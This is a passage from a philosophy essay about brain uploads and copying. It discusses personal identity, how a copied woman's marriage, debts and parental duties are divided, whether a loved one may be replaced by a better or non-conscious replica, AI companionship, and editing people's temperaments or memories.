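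The second experiment replaced teletransportation with surgery. Doctors put each half of Derek's brain into a new body, and 73% said that he hugged both his wife and his mother, though only 51% placed him in both recovery rooms. The next three experiments had Derek collect things from Venus and Mars, to see what would make people change their minds:

- What he collected made no difference. People gave similar answers whether it was a shirt and trousers or his infant son and daughter.
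- Nor did time. The two travellers spent a second, an hour or a week on their planets.
- Nor did a physical change, in which one gained five pounds and the other lost five.

In these three, between 77% and 80% said that Derek collected both items himself, and between 77% and 88% placed him on both planets. The sixth experiment used a much shorter story with exact clock times, in case the earlier stories had confused people. Of those who read the two-traveller version, 88% agreed that the same person had fetched the shirt and the trousers, compared with 8% of those who read a version in which a maid fetched the trousers.

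This is good evidence that the ordinary idea of a person doesn't rule out being in two places at once. It is weaker evidence about Ana. In the last four experiments, the travellers step back into the machine and a single Derek arrives home holding both items. Parfit had already said that it is natural to speak of one person when a mind divides to work on an exam question and then reunites, but he thought the case was different for two bodies living at opposite ends of the earth. The fewest people put Derek in both places in the two stories with no reunion, although Weaver and Turri worded the question differently there. The original Derek never stays behind while a copy walks around. The two Dereks also never come to want different things, a possibility that Weaver and Turri leave to future research.

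The wording of such surveys can also mislead. *One—But Not the Same* points out that people can use "same person" to mean something other than one and the same individual. A woman may say that her husband isn't the same person since the war and still believe he is the man she married. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that a very minimal account of what it takes to survive best explains people's judgements. That fits Weaver and Turri's results, in which few participants thought that Derek was gone.

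Woike and colleagues found more resistance when people imagined splitting themselves. They told 704 Americans that a hyperspace accident would turn each of them into two people. The participant's memories, personality, body, friends and possessions would each go to one of the two, and the other would get a random stranger's. Participants then divided $100,000 in compensation between the two people. They gave more to whoever had their memories and whoever had their personality, but body, friends and possessions made no reliable difference. On average they rejected the statement that they would be two people, though some agreed strongly. The experiment didn't include a case like Ana's, in which the upload and the original would each have all of her memories and personality.

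### Is it still the same marriage?

Ana's marriage might end even if she survives as the upload, and if Parfit is right, it might survive even if she strictly speaking doesn't. In "Are Persons Bodies?" (1970), Bernard Williams raised a related worry about love by imagining a world where people are copied from a prototype, so that there are many Mary Smiths. A man who loves one of them just because she is a Mary Smith seems to love the type rather than the woman in front of him, much as someone can love an opera and be content with any decent performance. Williams thought that much of what we call loving a person would not survive in such a world, and that we should therefore not look down on love's dependence on particular bodies.

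Parfit replied that copying people need not turn love for a person into love for a type. A man who has spent years with one Mary Smith can love her and feel little for another Mary Smith who has never met him. If a machine then destroyed her body and produced a replica, he could go on loving the replica, and Parfit thought he should. Unlike the other Mary Smiths, the replica would remember their years together and love him back.

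Parfit's reply, like Kolodny's account of love, emphasizes shared history. But the upload started running this morning, so it is unclear whether she has a history with Ben or only memories of one.

Philosophers call an accurate impression of a past experience a *quasi-memory* if that experience caused it in the right way, no matter who had the experience. The upload at least quasi-remembers the quarrel with Ben. She is in a much better position than the couple the company created overnight with memories of a marriage that never happened, because her memories are true and she has them because of what Ben and Ana did.

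A shared history also shapes how a couple behave with each other. Ana finishes Ben's jokes, and he has learned when to leave her alone. The scan copies the habits Ana formed, and Ben still has his. But it may not copy the standing that comes from having done things to each other. Ana said something cruel in the quarrel, and if the upload is a different person, it isn't obvious that she can apologise for it.

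If she can't, Ben can't hold the cruelty against her either. It would be unfair of him to treat her as Ana when he is angry and as a stranger when she wants comfort. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of a digital mind may share responsibility for what one of them did. They point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two instances may resemble each other more than a person resembles her much younger self. If the upload inherits blame for this reason, she should also inherit thanks and affection.

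After a destructive scan, the upload has most of what gave Ben his reasons to love Ana, and the marriage can go on if both of them want it to. But Ben may believe, as animalists do, that his wife has died, and he wouldn't be abandoning her if he grieved and declined to resume the marriage. He would still owe the upload something, because she has just woken up in a strange place, she loves him, and he can hurt her more than anyone else can.

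### One Ben and two Anas

If the scan leaves Ana unharmed, one woman goes home with Ben and another runs on the company's server. Call them Home Ana and Server Ana. Both remember marrying Ben and promising to nurse him through his last illness. Both remember borrowing €20,000 from her brother, and giving birth to Eva, who is now nine. (They also both remember agreeing to the scan, though whether that agreement binds Server Ana is a separate matter.)

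The copying should leave Ben, the brother and Eva with at least what each could expect from Ana before the scan, but it needn't give them more. Two simpler rules give bad results. If Home Ana keeps everything because she is the original, Server Ana loses her whole family overnight and owes them nothing. If both women keep everything, Ben has two wives and the brother collects €40,000.

The debt is the easiest case. The brother should get his €20,000 back only once, so the two Anas share the debt. Joint and several liability suits this case, because it lets a lender demand the full sum from any of the borrowers but not collect it twice. Between the two women, whoever keeps the money should repay the debt. If Home Ana keeps the flat and the savings, she should repay her brother. Otherwise anyone could escape their debts by making a copy, assigning the debts to it and keeping the money.

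They also share the promise to nurse Ben, who wanted care from someone who knows him, not money. Home Ana can lift him and cook for him, and Server Ana can keep him company while Home Ana sleeps. If Home Ana dies first, the whole promise falls to Server Ana, who can hire someone to do the lifting and keep talking to Ben herself. A strict voluntarist will object that Server Ana has never promised anybody anything, since she didn't exist when Ana made the promise. But we would think badly of her for using that excuse if she had been Ana's only successor, and Ben relied on the promise just as much even though the company left the original alive.

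The marriage passes to Home Ana because a marriage like Ana and Ben's is exclusive, and she can carry it on without displacing anyone who is living it. Ben also married one person, and a technician can't give him a second wife by copying Ana. Home Ana's claim can't rest simply on her being the real one, because on Parfit's view Server Ana has Relation R to the woman who made the vows just as Home Ana does. All three can live as a threesome if they want to, but they would be starting a new arrangement rather than inheriting one.

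Server Ana's duty to be faithful therefore lapses, since it would be cruel to hold her to a marriage she can't have. Like a soldier who was believed dead and comes back to find his wife remarried, she has lost her spouse without doing anything wrong. She should hear this from Ben, not from the company. He should probably keep talking to her if they can both bear it. Home Ana may dislike the calls, but she agreed to be scanned, and Server Ana also remembers agreeing.

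Both Anas love Eva as a mother does, and each owes her care. One parent's care doesn't discharge the other's duty, so even if Ben read to Eva every night, Ana would still have a duty to take an interest in her. Eva can be hurt if someone with her mother's voice loses interest in her, even though a strict causal account of parental duty might exempt Server Ana because a different woman brought Eva into the world.

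Both Anas have a mother's duty to Eva, but that doesn't give them both custody, because custody exists for the child's sake. Eva should presumably go on living with Ben and Home Ana, and talk to Server Ana as often as is good for her. At nine, Eva is old enough to say what she thinks of the arrangement. If the calls frighten her, Server Ana should stay away for a while, and would still be acting as her mother by doing so.

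Letting every copy keep the original's relationships wouldn't work if there were many copies. A hundred copies of Ana could still repay one debt between them, but her child Eva couldn't have a hundred mothers calling every bedtime. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, partly to reduce the incentive to make them. A family court might need a similar rule so that nobody could get more time with a child by copying themselves.

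### Ten years later

After ten years the two Anas are different women. Home Ana has aged alongside Ben and has mostly stopped noticing his temper. Server Ana has colleagues Ben has never met. If the company has run her at ten times human speed, she has experienced a hundred years since the scan, and her twenty years of marriage are a fairly small part of her life.

Server Ana has changed since the scan, but that doesn't release her from what Ana owed, and neither she nor Home Ana is released because the two have grown apart from each other. Home Ana has changed since the scan too. If Server Ana runs at normal speed, each of them is ten years removed from the woman who was scanned, and getting ten years older doesn't cancel a person's loan.

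Server Ana's commitments might weaken as she grows more distant from the original Ana. Parfit separated continuity, an overlapping chain of links, from connectedness, the direct links themselves, such as remembering a particular day or still holding to a particular plan. Connectedness fades, and he thought it defensible to say that a commitment weakens as it does. After her subjective century, server Ana may be continuous with Ana but hardly connected to her. If Ben falls ill then, it seems too much to ask her to sit with him every night, though she could still pay for a good nurse. Her debt to her brother is different because he lent the money without caring whether she would remember him fondly, so if neither woman has repaid him, both still owe it.

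Promises made *to* Ana are harder to handle. Suppose Ben once promised her never to sell her mother's house. Home Ana now wants to sell it, and Server Ana, who remembers growing up there, begs him not to. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land away and makes his wife promise to hold him to it even if he changes his mind. When he does change his mind in middle age, she feels that only the young man could have released her, and that he is no longer there. Ben has two people who might release him, and they disagree. The day after the scan, he would have needed both to release him. After ten years, it seems fair to let whose release he needs depend on who still has a stake in the house, which may mean asking Server Ana even if she hasn't spoken to him since the scan.

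As the inherited duties fade or are fulfilled, what each Ana has done since the scan matters more. Home Ana's marriage now includes a decade that Server Ana had no part in. If Home Ana dies, Ben and Server Ana might marry, but they would have to choose each other again, and he has no right to assume that she has been waiting for him. Eva is now nineteen, so nobody has custody of her. If Server Ana rang her every evening during that decade, Eva has two mothers. If the company refused to connect them, Server Ana remembers Eva only as a nine-year-old, and the company can't cite their distance as proof that she was never Eva's mother.

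## May other people be replaced by better or simulated ones?

Copying Ana gives her family a spare wife and mother, and an operator could also make a spare husband. In the simplest version of the case, the scan destroyed Ana's brain and the company runs a single upload of her. Ben calls every evening, and every few weeks he loses his temper. The company builds a companion, New Ben, who has Ben's face, voice and jokes but not his temper. It could offer New Ben to Ana openly, and she could say no. Or it could block Ben's calls one evening and put New Ben on the line without her ever knowing.

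Replacing Ben secretly wrongs both spouses, because the company makes a decision that belongs to them. This does not explain what Ana loses when New Ben takes Ben's place. New Ben is kinder than Ben and just as funny, so a well-meaning operator may think she is better off. If she is, it is hard to see why she should refuse the replacement when the company asks her first.

### Why not trade up?

Ana would probably explain her love for Ben by mentioning his good qualities, such as that he makes her laugh and is patient with her mother. If those qualities are her reasons for loving him, she has better reasons to love someone who has more of them. Philosophers call this the *trading-up* problem. *The Individual as an Object of Love* (2023) lists it among several problems that Troy Jollimore raised using Dante Alighieri's love for Beatrice. If Dante loves Beatrice for her valuable qualities, he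 seems to have reason to leave her for any woman who has them to a higher degree. He should also love everyone whose qualities match hers, and anybody who thinks his love is justified ought to love Beatrice too.

Few people love like that, but some philosophers have thought that they should, or that they secretly do. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau traces the idea to Plato's *Symposium*, in which the priestess Diotima teaches that people love only the good. A lover should begin with one beautiful body, notice that others are beautiful too, and eventually leave individuals behind. Pascal argued that if smallpox would end a man's love for a woman, then he loved her beauty and not her. The same goes for her judgement or her memory, and once we take away all her qualities, there seems to be nothing left to love. Grau replies that Pascal offers a false choice between loving a list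 of qualities and loving something behind them that has no qualities. Ana loves a particular man who has qualities, just as a table is a particular thing that is brown and wooden. Grau admits that this describes what she loves but doesn't explain why it is reasonable to stay with him when a better man is available.

### What makes Ben irreplaceable?

Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that love doesn't transfer to someone who "scores" higher, and he found this puzzling. His essay "Love's Bond", in *The Examined Life* (1989), suggests an explanation based on the desire of two people in love to form a *we*. What happens to one then matters to the other as if it had happened to both, they stop making certain decisions alone, and each comes to think of the pair as part of who they are. If Ana and Ben form such a *we*, Ana could no more want to swap Ben for a better husband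 than to swap herself for a better woman who would enjoy her life more.

This fits how people in long marriages often talk, but it is less clear that it gives Ana a reason to stay. A wife who depends on a cruel husband may also feel that leaving would destroy part of her, and she might be better off without that part. Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, finds another weakness in *The Examined Life*, which explains why love doesn't transfer by appealing to the thought that nobody else could have precisely the beloved's traits. He compares this kind of uniqueness to a job description so specific that only one applicant fits it. That applicant is still replaceable in principle and keeps the job only because nobody else who fits has turned up. This gives Ben little comfort, since a company that can scan brains may be able to produce someone else with his traits.

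Velleman's own answer comes from Kant, who distinguishes things with a *price*, which an equivalent can replace, from persons, who have a *dignity* that allows no equivalent. Velleman explains how everyone can have the same dignity and still be irreplaceable by separating judging a person's value from appreciating it. Ana can judge that Ben and her dentist have the same value, but appreciating either man properly means attending to him as he is and refusing to compare him with others. Love, for Velleman, is an "arresting awareness" of this value that lowers our emotional defences. The company therefore goes wrong if it shows Ana a chart comparing Ben and New Ben on twelve traits, even if the chart is accurate.

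Still, Ben and Ana's dentist both have dignity, so dignity can't explain why Ana lowered her defences only towards Ben. Lord, in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, remarks that a woman will take little comfort in learning that she is lovable on the same grounds as her romantic rival. He suggests that just as every red thing is a particular shade of red, every person has dignity in a particular way, through their own features. Ana can therefore love Ben for his particular version of something that everyone has. Lord also describes a husband who grows secretive, irritable and reckless with age. He thinks it would be monstrous to forbid the wife to go on loving him, and his view allows her to, because her husband is still a person. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Ana shouldn't love a man with a temper. But New Ben also has dignity in his own way, and the comparison with colours doesn't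 explain why Ana should prefer Ben's.

Kolodny's appeal to the relationship does give Ana an answer, since New Ben hasn't spent twenty years with her. Grau reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which the replacement is no better than the original. A close friend moves permanently to another planet exactly like Earth, and a perfect duplicate, made just before she leaves, takes over her job and friendships here. Most people would find this disturbing, even though the duplicate has every quality the friend had. Now suppose you leave instead, and your friend stays behind with your duplicate. If she doesn't mind at all, you may wonder whether she ever loved you. Ben could wonder the same about Ana if it didn't bother her to have New Ben in his place. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* also argues that treating a loved person as irreplaceable has a moral side, which other accounts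 have neglected.

Grau says that something has *unique value* for us when we would refuse even an exact duplicate in its place. Since a duplicate has the same intrinsic properties, this value must come from the thing's relations to other things, such as its history. But history isn't always enough to make something irreplaceable. A collector may want a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played and not care which one. Grau thinks that lovers become irreplaceable to each other through a history that nobody else can share, in which they acted together and were responsible for what they did.

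Matthes (2013) argues in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that historically valuable things are only sometimes irreplaceable. They give us a connection with the past, he argues, and that connection can survive a suitable replacement. If Ben mattered to Ana only as a link to her youth, an old school friend might do nearly as well. But Ana and Ben also have an ongoing relationship, in which they quarrel, make up and plan the summer together.

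The appeal to history works best if the company built New Ben from photographs and old messages. If it instead scanned Ben and edited out his temper, leaving aside whether he agreed, New Ben would remember the wedding because Ben was there. Ana could hardly call him a stranger, since she is an upload herself and asks Ben to accept her as his wife on much the same grounds. She could still object that Ben is around and still in the marriage, and that New Ben would take his place. She might also find that the edit had cut New Ben off from some of their history. He would remember shouting at her in the old quarrel, but if he could no longer imagine being that angry, his apology would sound like an apology on someone else's behalf.

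### Keeping what already exists

Ana's reasons for refusing New Ben have so far been personal, but the political philosopher G. A. Cohen offers one that outsiders can share. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argues that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with somewhat more valuable ones. Someone who always takes the better replacement cares only about how much value things have, and not about the things themselves.

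Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something that already exists. In *particular valuing*, a person values a thing as the very thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. A tourist can value an old chapel this way on her first visit. In *personal valuing*, a person values a thing because of its connection with her own life. Cohen had used the same worn eraser for decades, and he would have been sorry to lose it even if he could have replaced it with one of exactly the same shape. He didn't expect anyone else to feel that way about it.

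Ana values Ben in both ways. The company can't value him personally, because it doesn't share a life with him. But it can recognise that a decent twenty-year marriage is an existing good, and that the chance to replace it with a better one doesn't by itself justify destroying it. Cohen meant this as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh. It also applies only to what is valuable, so it gives nobody a reason to preserve Ben's temper for its own sake, although changing Ben raises other problems.

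Cohen's principle favours Ben only until a conscious New Ben exists, because New Ben is then an existing valuable thing too. If the company regrets the swap and deletes New Ben to put the original back, it destroys something the principle gives it reason to keep.

### When the substitute isn't conscious

New Ben may instead be a replica that has no experiences, in which case nobody receives Ana's affection. Velleman suggests that when we love people, we are responding to their own capacity to love. If he is right, Ana is responding to something that New Ben doesn't have. Either way, Ana and New Ben can't value each other.

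Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) considers what would happen if partners like this became common. It starts from a joke about a utopia where everyone lives in a volcano lair with "catgirls", Yudkowsky's word for romantic partners who aren't conscious. He asks whether any part of human life is as complicated as romance. Romance means dealing with another brain, and sympathy entangles the two people, so that one winces when the other does. In his view, if people redirected the pleasure of romance to something simpler, humanity would lose its most complex kind of fun. Yudkowsky thinks human life could easily collapse into "sterile simplicity" if it lost even one major value.

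He also worries that people would drift apart. Men and women didn't evolve to make each other happy, and he imagines each sex retreating to its own side of the galaxy with optimised partners. He would rather change people's desires and behaviour slightly and keep the interest of loving someone "who isn't tailored to your desires". But he concedes that he can't quite argue that his wish for humankind to stay together binds anyone who doesn't share it. Ana might therefore consider his worry before she accepts a replica, but it doesn't justify anyone else in stopping her.

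One commenter objects that a designed partner needn't be simple. The world's best chess player might get more interesting games from a computer than from people, and a partner designed for a person's flourishing, rather than just for easy company, might be better than any human. Another commenter replies that the chess player still misses the chance to play with actual friends. That reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the argument from complexity, because if complexity were what mattered, a sufficiently difficult replica would be enough.

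Yudkowsky's answer in the comments no longer depends on complexity. He says anyone who sympathises with a thing that has no feelings is either deceiving herself or changing what she values. Ana can worry about New Ben's hard day only if she forgets that nobody had a hard day. If she remembers and stops worrying, she loses part of what she had in her evenings with Ben.

Other commenters doubt that this matters as much. One imagines an early farmer who fears the grain silo because it makes food too simple. The commenter grants that cheap food did destroy an older idea of what it is to be human, the way a chicken destroys its egg by hatching. Another asks which is worse for people who never find a partner, a lover who isn't conscious or involuntary celibacy. The question is fair, since Carla, the upload on the same server who has outlived everyone who knew her, might well prefer New Ben's company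 to silence. Ana isn't in Carla's position, because Ben is still trying to call. A third commenter sees nothing wrong with having an artificial lover alongside a good relationship, which may be right if both partners know.

One commenter thinks the problem will never arise, because most people will want conscious companions, and the easiest way to make a companion that convincingly seems conscious is probably to make one that is. If so, Ana's affection would be for a conscious being, and people would have to consider New Ben's welfare.

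### What if Ana never finds out?

The choice Yudkowsky poses between self-deception and changed values applies only if Ana knows what New Ben is. If the company makes the swap in secret, she goes on worrying about her husband's hard day without any self-deception, because the company has misled her.

Nozick's best-known thought experiment, the *experience machine* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is about this kind of contentment. The machine can give a person whatever experiences she likes. She could believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with wires attached to her head. Nozick expected most of us to refuse, because we want to do things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the matching experiences. Secretly replacing Ben with New Ben puts Ana in a similar position, except that only one person is missing from her life. She thinks she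 is cheering Ben up, but New Ben has no feelings, and the real Ben is at home wondering why she has stopped answering.

Nozick lets everyone else plug into the experience machine as well, so that nobody needs to stay outside to look after others. This is a reasonable way to isolate the question of whether a person's wellbeing consists only of her experiences, but it also removes from the example anyone who might object to her plugging in, such as her husband.

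People might refuse the machine merely because they dislike giving up whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. Felipe De Brigard's "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010) tested for this by reversing the case. He asked small groups of American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine by mistake and could now either stay connected or return to reality. Among those who were told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. So did 87% of those told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

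For comparison, Dan Weijers gave people a version of Nozick's original case, in which they start in reality, and 84% declined to plug in ("Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!", 2014). Among De Brigard's students, 54% chose reality when the case had them already living in a machine and told them nothing about the alternative. If we can compare figures from different people and different wordings, the starting point accounts for about thirty percentage points. This large effect undermines the confident use that philosophers have made of the refusals. But status quo bias can't explain why more than half of the students would leave the only life they knew for one they had heard nothing about.

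It is also not obvious that bias explains all thirty points. A student who turns down a fortune in Monaco may do so because she wants to keep her sister. The scenario implies that the sister was never real, but wanting to keep her is still different from staying with an electricity supplier out of inertia.

Weijers also tried to remove the effect of the starting point by asking people what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. Opinions split almost evenly, and Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes.

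The refusals are therefore weak evidence about wellbeing in general, but the objection to the secret swap doesn't depend on them. Ana wants to talk to Ben, and the company has misled her into believing that she does. Even if she is no worse off, she isn't getting what she wants, and Ben has lost his wife. A commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* sensibly proposes that, at a minimum, nobody should ever have an artificial partner without knowing what it is.

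### Could an artificial friend be better than Ben?

Suppose, then, that the company is honest about New Ben. Some philosophers think he could be a real friend even if he has no feelings. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, define friendship as a relationship in which a clear majority of the interactions are rewarding and each party has positive intentions towards the other. They deny that it also requires particular emotions. A stoic friend may help a grieving person more than one paralysed by sympathy, and people with depersonalisation disorder, who can't feel the usual emotions, still value their friends and act accordingly. A con artist who has grown fond of his victim, however, still isn't a friend.

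Munn and Weijers argue that an AI could meet this definition if its designers make its user's wellbeing one of its goals. It would also be available at any hour and never get sick of anyone. They mention a married woman with several human friends who called her Replika, a companion chatbot, her best friend. They also cite a survey in which 131 members of a Replika forum rated how human-like they found it, with an average score of 4.22 on a five-point scale. Most people who join such a forum enjoy the product, so the survey is weak evidence of how everyone else would feel.

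Their definition explains why Ana might sincerely call a replica her friend. But if friendship consists mostly of rewarding interactions, the definition gives her no reason to prefer an old friend to a more rewarding new one. Munn and Weijers don't draw that conclusion. They say human-AI friendships are valuable so long as they don't replace or deter more valuable relationships, and that nothing in their argument is a reason to abandon human friends. This supports letting New Ben keep Ana company on evenings when Ben is out, but not blocking Ben's calls. Their remark about con artists also applies to the company. If the company designed New Ben to keep Ana paying her subscription, it is doubtful that he has good intentions towards her in any sense.

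The forum post *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI* goes further and claims that AIs will make better friends and partners than humans in practically every way, because developers can train them to be patient, funny and brave more consistently than humans are. It predicts that most people who discovered that their closest friend had always been a robot would still care about the friend, because the shared memories and emotional connection would remain. This is plausible, but shared memories and emotional connection are reasons to keep the friend one already has. By the same reasoning, Ana should keep her husband even if the alternative has a better temper.

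A commenter on the post objects that AI friends would probably be too pliable and would have no independent lives. Training one to *seem* independent wouldn't help, because it would act independent in whatever way its human friend found convincing. For example, the company may make New Ben sulk now and then because it has noticed that Ana distrusts a husband who never sulks. When Ben laughs at one of her jokes, Ana learns that he found it funny, but she can't learn as much from a companion whose makers have tailored his laughter to her.

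A conscious New Ben with interests of his own could avoid this problem, and he could love Ana back. But then the company has made a person in order to give him to her. Another commenter asks whether it is a form of slavery to create a conscious being whose core motivation is to date you. Nobody chooses whom they fall in love with, so the lack of choice can't be the whole objection. New Ben's position is peculiar because the company picked the woman for him, made her the centre of his life and then let her decide whether to accept him. If she says no, his misery is the foreseeable result of how the company designed him, and the company owes him a life that doesn't depend on her.

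Ana may leave Ben for a conscious New Ben, as she may leave him for anyone else. She would be ending one marriage and starting another, and she might be happier in the new one. But she would still have lost Ben, and a kinder New Ben wouldn't make up for that loss, just as a happy second marriage doesn't mean the first husband never mattered. If she grew bored with New Ben, she couldn't simply send him back, because he would have a history with her too.

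In some roles, a person can't be replaced even by someone better. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which machines can do every task better than people, and asks what would be left for people to do. Part of his answer is that others may want a particular person to do something, and no substitute can then do it for that person. If Ana's brother gets married, he will want his sister there. A wittier guest who knew all the family stories could go in her place, but Ana would still have missed the wedding.

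Ben wants Ana in the same way, and she wants him. If the company gave him a replica of her as well, each of them could spend the evening with a patient, attentive substitute, and neither would talk to the person they wanted to talk to.

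## May a system correct people's flaws or repair their relationships?

Suppose Ben becomes an upload too, and he and Ana live in a simulated flat on the company's server. The company could now give Ana a calmer husband by editing Ben, without building a New Ben. It could remove his temper overnight. It could also delete the old quarrel, including Ben's shouting and Ana's cruel remark, from both their memories, so that neither would know there had been anything to forgive.

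Editing out Ben's temper seems kinder than replacing him, because nobody else takes his place and he may be glad of the change. Even Yudkowsky, who distrusts tailored partners, would accept slight changes to men and women to help them get along better. Ana may or may not have a reason to object, depending on what she values about life with Ben as he is.

### "I wouldn't change a thing about him"

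If Ana says this about Ben, she could mean that she likes the temper itself, perhaps because he is funny when he rages at the printer. She could mean that she loves Ben, who happens to have a temper, whether or not he improves. Or she could be thinking of the twenty years they have lived with it, including his walks round the block and his apologies afterwards.

Ana's liking for Ben's temper gives him little reason to keep it. The forum post *A Self-Dialogue on The Value Proposition of Romantic Relationships* considers a partner who is drawn to whatever you are most ashamed of. Its reaction is "yuck", because such a partner wants you to be a worse person by your own standards, though some people would find this wonderful. Ben could make the same objection to Ana. Still, if the temper that makes him shout at her also makes him stand up to the landlord who cheats her mother, he might not want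 to lose all of it. The company should find out what else a flaw does before removing it.

If Ana loves Ben, flaws included, she has reason to resist any edit so large that it would make him a different person, but less reason to resist a small one. The forum post claims that, in any one area of life, a partner can't both treat you as good enough and push you to improve. Commenters reply that a partner can notice how you could be better without judging you to be bad, and might even love you partly for wanting to grow. That seems right, so Ana can love Ben now and still hope that he shouts less next year.

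Someone who cares about Ben and Ana's history should worry more about deleting the memory of their quarrel than about removing Ben's temper. If the company removes his temper tomorrow, the last twenty years stay as they were, provided that he can still understand why he used to get so angry. But if it deletes the memory of the quarrel, he and Ana lose part of what they know about those years.

### Is Ana just used to him?

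An operator might suspect that Ana defends her marriage only because it is the one she has. *A Self-Dialogue* begins from a similar suspicion. Its author looked at relationships that people said they valued highly, and most seemed to him worth little or harmful on balance. This is one outsider's impression, and he thinks he may be missing something. But there is better evidence that people favour what they already have.

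*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% wanted the reliable service. Ana may likewise be defending her husband's temperament because she is used to it, and she might have defended a placid temperament if she had married a placid man.

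Bostrom and Ord use the term "status quo bias" only for an inappropriate preference for things as they are. They discuss an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this need not be irrational. If a few minutes with a mug can make it reasonable to prefer that mug, twenty years of marriage can make it reasonable for Ana to prefer her husband as he is. She is more likely to be biased if she also claims that a marriage with a temper in it is better than the same marriage without one.

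### Would anyone add a temper?

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to check such claims. People who think it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction are asked whether it would also be bad to change it in the other. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present amount is about right, and if they can't, we should suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity which could take many values has only a few from which a small change either way makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one of them.

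Nobody thinks that Ben's temper should be worse. Someone who also thinks it shouldn't be any milder therefore has to explain what is so good about its present strength. They might mention the risk of a botched edit, or the cost to Ana of unlearning her habits. Bostrom and Ord have a second test that takes such costs into account, and it works for Ben as follows:

1. A fault in the server is about to make Ben angrier. The company can offset it with a permanent edit that calms him, and Ben agrees.
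2. Years later, engineers repair the fault. If nobody does anything, Ben will become calmer than he has ever been.
3. Should the company now make him angrier, to bring him back to normal?

Almost everybody would say no. But if it is good to leave him calmer at the end, there is a strong case that it would have been good to calm him in the first place, whether or not there was a fault. Asking whether anyone would add a temper to a man who had never had one raises the same issue.

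So the temper probably isn't worth keeping for its effects, but Ben wouldn't necessarily be better with no temper at all. Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less decisive about large changes, and a man who can never get angry may put up with things he shouldn't. They also use the test only to judge whether a change would have good consequences, and leave open whether other moral rules forbid it. We therefore can't use the test to decide whether the company may edit Ben without asking him.

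Bostrom and Ord also mostly set aside the idea that a state of affairs can be better or worse because of how it came about. Ana finds this kind of value in their history. Nobody would give a couple a false memory of a quarrel, and it also seems wrong to delete a true one. A memory is supposed to match what happened, which is a good explanation of why a change in either direction is bad. We don't need status quo bias to explain why people want to leave memories as they are.

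The case of Ben's temper is less clear. Ana may treasure the evening when Ben first walked out of the room instead of shouting, and nobody could create an evening like that for another couple by giving the husband a temper. But she can still treasure it after Ben's temper is gone, as people treasure having got through an illness together without wanting the illness back.

### Would Ana still recognise him?

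Ana might accept a calmer Ben in theory and then find that he feels like a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied a similar experience in families affected by neurodegenerative disease. They recruited 248 people through online support groups. Of these, 114 were close to someone with Alzheimer's disease and 76 to someone with frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest or unfeeling. The other 58 were close to someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison. About three-quarters described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

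Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 character traits since falling ill. The main analysis compared the 15 traits most closely tied to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with the 15 least tied to it, such as humour and curiosity. Participants also answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. In one, they rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average answer was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases disrupted daily life to about the same degree, so general severity doesn't explain the difference.

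Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change mattered when the others were held constant. Moral change was by far the best predictor of how much patients seemed to have become someone else. A difference of one standard deviation in moral change predicted a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in how changed the patient seemed. Language problems had a small effect (0.15 on the same scale). Memory loss, depression and changes in the less moral traits had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was higher, at 0.28, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero.

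Participants also said how much their relationship with the patient had deteriorated. Moral change predicted this too (0.59), but the link almost disappeared (0.06) once the analysis included whether the patient seemed like the same person. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that moral change damages relationships because it makes people feel that they have lost the person they knew. They also tested whether a failing relationship makes the patient seem different, and found weaker links. But participants answered everything in a single survey, which can't establish which came first. An unhappy marriage may also make a wife more likely to say that her husband seems like a stranger.

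If the results apply to uploads, the company is most likely to make Ben unrecognisable to Ana by changing his moral traits. Strohminger and Nichols count composure among the 15 traits least tied to morality. An edit that only made Ben more composed might therefore leave him recognisable, but one that also weakened his loyalty or sense of justice might not.

We can't assume that findings about damage also apply to improvements. The patients had a disease that nobody chose, and none of the participants was living with a husband whom a company had made kinder. The finding about memory loss also doesn't make it acceptable to delete the quarrel. Even if Ana easily recognises a husband who has forgotten it, the company may have wronged him.

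### Strengthening love

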